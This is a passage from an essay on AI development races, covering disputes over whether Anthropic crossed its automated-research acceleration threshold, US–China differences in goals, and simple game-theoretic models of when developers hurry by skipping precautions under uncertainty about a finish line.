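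The hardest tasks to automate may be those whose results are hard to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* finds that AI can often complete very large software jobs when the results are easy to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones. When they asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and his colleagues have moved closer to the other side's position since 2025. They now call self-improvement a serious possibility and plan to measure progress towards it, but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects on society.

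The reviewers' verdict is evidence against the claim that AI had already automated research by mid-2026, but it doesn't show how long the gap will last. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticised their agents' judgment in November. The researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

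AI may also become dangerous before it reaches any general milestone. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's view that "jagged intelligence" makes AGI a poor marker, since AI could already have dangerous capabilities while still being weak in other areas. Uneven progress therefore weakens the case for a single line, but it doesn't make AI safer.

### A threshold with a number

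Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold that should be easier to recognise than AGI. Cotra explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. The threshold is a warning, not the end of a race, but people would need the same kind of evidence to recognise a finish line in automated research.

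In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the research speedup from AI below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the report. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of July 15 had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's work that Anthropic already had.

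Better data might not have settled the matter. METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A rival judging whether Anthropic had crossed a line would have even less information than METR could publish.

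A larger jump, such as a tenfold speedup in research, would be unmistakable even with an interval this wide. People could therefore miss the start of a steep rise and still recognise it later, but a racer deciding when to hurry or stop would want to know at the start.

### Different races

Even a clear line in automated research might not be everyone's goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress" because of government priorities and constraints on the industry. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the American effort to a series of sprints towards superintelligence and the Chinese one to a marathon. Companies differ too. In an interview discussed in *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that the leading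 model company could gain a runaway advantage once copies of its model learned from every job they did. Nadella rejected the idea of AGI.

The contest rule introduced earlier shows how different goals change a race. Suppose the United States values having the most advanced AI at 80, while China values it at 20 because it cares more about putting AI to use. With r = 1, the United States spends 12.8 on this contest in equilibrium and China spends 3.2. If both valued the prize at 80, each would spend 20.

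Now suppose the United States wrongly believes that China also values the prize at 80. It spends 20 because it expects a close race, but China's best reply is to spend nothing, so China puts its effort elsewhere. An American observer who measured only the most advanced models would conclude that China was losing, although China might be ahead in the contest it cared about.

A model with one measure of progress can't represent two countries running different races. Each could lead its own, so neither need become discouraged and ease off. Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption matters more than invention, but in 2025 they found China well behind the United States in cloud computing, digitisation and workforce training, so China might not win the adoption race it has chosen.

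The separate races would merge if superintelligence let its owner win all the others. This returns to the question of lasting advantage, because a lead in models would have to win the other races before rivals caught up. China might also come to believe that such a lead could win them all, which would raise its valuation from 20 towards 80. Its present priorities are therefore evidence about today's race but only weak evidence of how it would respond if American companies seemed close to automating research.

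### What belief in a line does

Countries can race toward a line that doesn't exist if they think it might. In Abraham and colleagues' model, if the winner gets 80 more than the loser, a country that accelerates alone gains 24 from its better chance of winning. If the country thinks there is only a 25% chance that such a prize exists, the expected gain falls to 6.

Suppose that if either country accelerates, both suffer an expected harm of 15. If both think there is a 25% chance that the prize exists, they can hold back, because neither would accept a harm of 15 for an expected gain of 6. But a country that is certain the prize exists will accelerate whatever its rival does, because its expected gain of 24 exceeds the harm. The doubtful country will then suffer the harm anyway, so it gains 6 by accelerating too. One country's certainty therefore leads both to race, and if the prize doesn't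 exist, both suffer the harm and gain nothing.

The doubtful country follows its rival into the race only because it thinks the prize might exist. If it ruled the prize out, it would have nothing to gain from racing in this model, though in practice it might still lose customers by holding back. Persuading a government that the line is unlikely may therefore do little to calm it once a rival is racing, but persuading the rival that believes in the line could stop the race.

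Companies can also affect their rivals by announcing that they have crossed a line. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companies have strong financial reasons to declare AGI because they have promised it to investors. If competitors believed such a declaration, even a false one, they might give up, as followers do in some patent races, or release an unfinished system in a last attempt to win.

### When nobody knows how far it is

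When developers are unsure where the line is, they are under pressure to hurry for more of the race. Suppose two developers advance in steps, and the first to reach the line wins a prize worth 100. After each step short of the line, the slower developer catches up by copying, so a lead doesn't carry over. At any step, a developer can hurry by skipping precautions, at an expected loss of 2. This raises its chance of arriving first by 25 percentage points, from 50% to 75% if its rival is careful and from 25% to 50% if its rival is also hurrying.

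If h is the chance that the next step reaches the line, given that the developers haven't reached it yet, the expected gain from hurrying is 25h. This outweighs the loss from hurrying when h is above 8%.

| What both developers believe about the line | Steps at which they hurry | Average number of hurried steps |
|---|---|---|
| It is at step 10 | Step 10 only | 1 |
| It is equally likely to be at any step from 6 to 15 | Steps 6 to 15 | 5.5 |
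| It is equally likely to be at any step from 1 to 100 | Steps 89 to 100 | 0.8 |

When the developers know the line is at step 10, they hurry only on that step and are careful on the nine before it. When the line could be anywhere from step 6 to step 15, they hurry from step 6 until they find it, because any of those steps could be the line. The gain from hurrying rises from 2.5 at step 6 to 25 at step 15, because each step that turns out not to be the line makes it more likely that the next one is. If every hurried step carries a 1% risk of disaster, the uncertainty raises the total risk from 1% to about 5%.

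Very great uncertainty about where the line is makes developers less likely to hurry, because the chance of winning at any one step becomes too small to justify hurrying. Doubt about whether a line exists has the same effect. If the developers think there is an even chance that there is no line, and otherwise expect it somewhere from step 6 to step 15, they hurry only at steps 14 and 15. But a large enough prize outweighs both effects. With a prize of 1,000, they would hurry at all ten steps even if they thought there was only a 10% chance that the line existed.

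Published forecasts leave the line's position very uncertain. In the *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved the median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved it from early 2032 to mid-2030. In the August update, another forecaster gave an Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, if development goes as fast as technically feasible. Assuming a constant yearly chance within each period, that is about 24% a year until 2030 and, if it hasn't arrived by then, about 13% a year for the next five years. A company that accepted this forecast would have some reason to hurry every year for most of a decade.

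Tests that ruled out a nearby line could shorten this period. If evaluators could show before step 6 that the line was at step 12 or later, the developers would have no reason to hurry until step 12. If the line was somewhere from step 12 to step 15, they would hurry through an average of 2.5 steps instead of 8.5. The dispute over whether Anthropic's research had doubled in speed suggests that evaluators can't yet make such fine distinctions.
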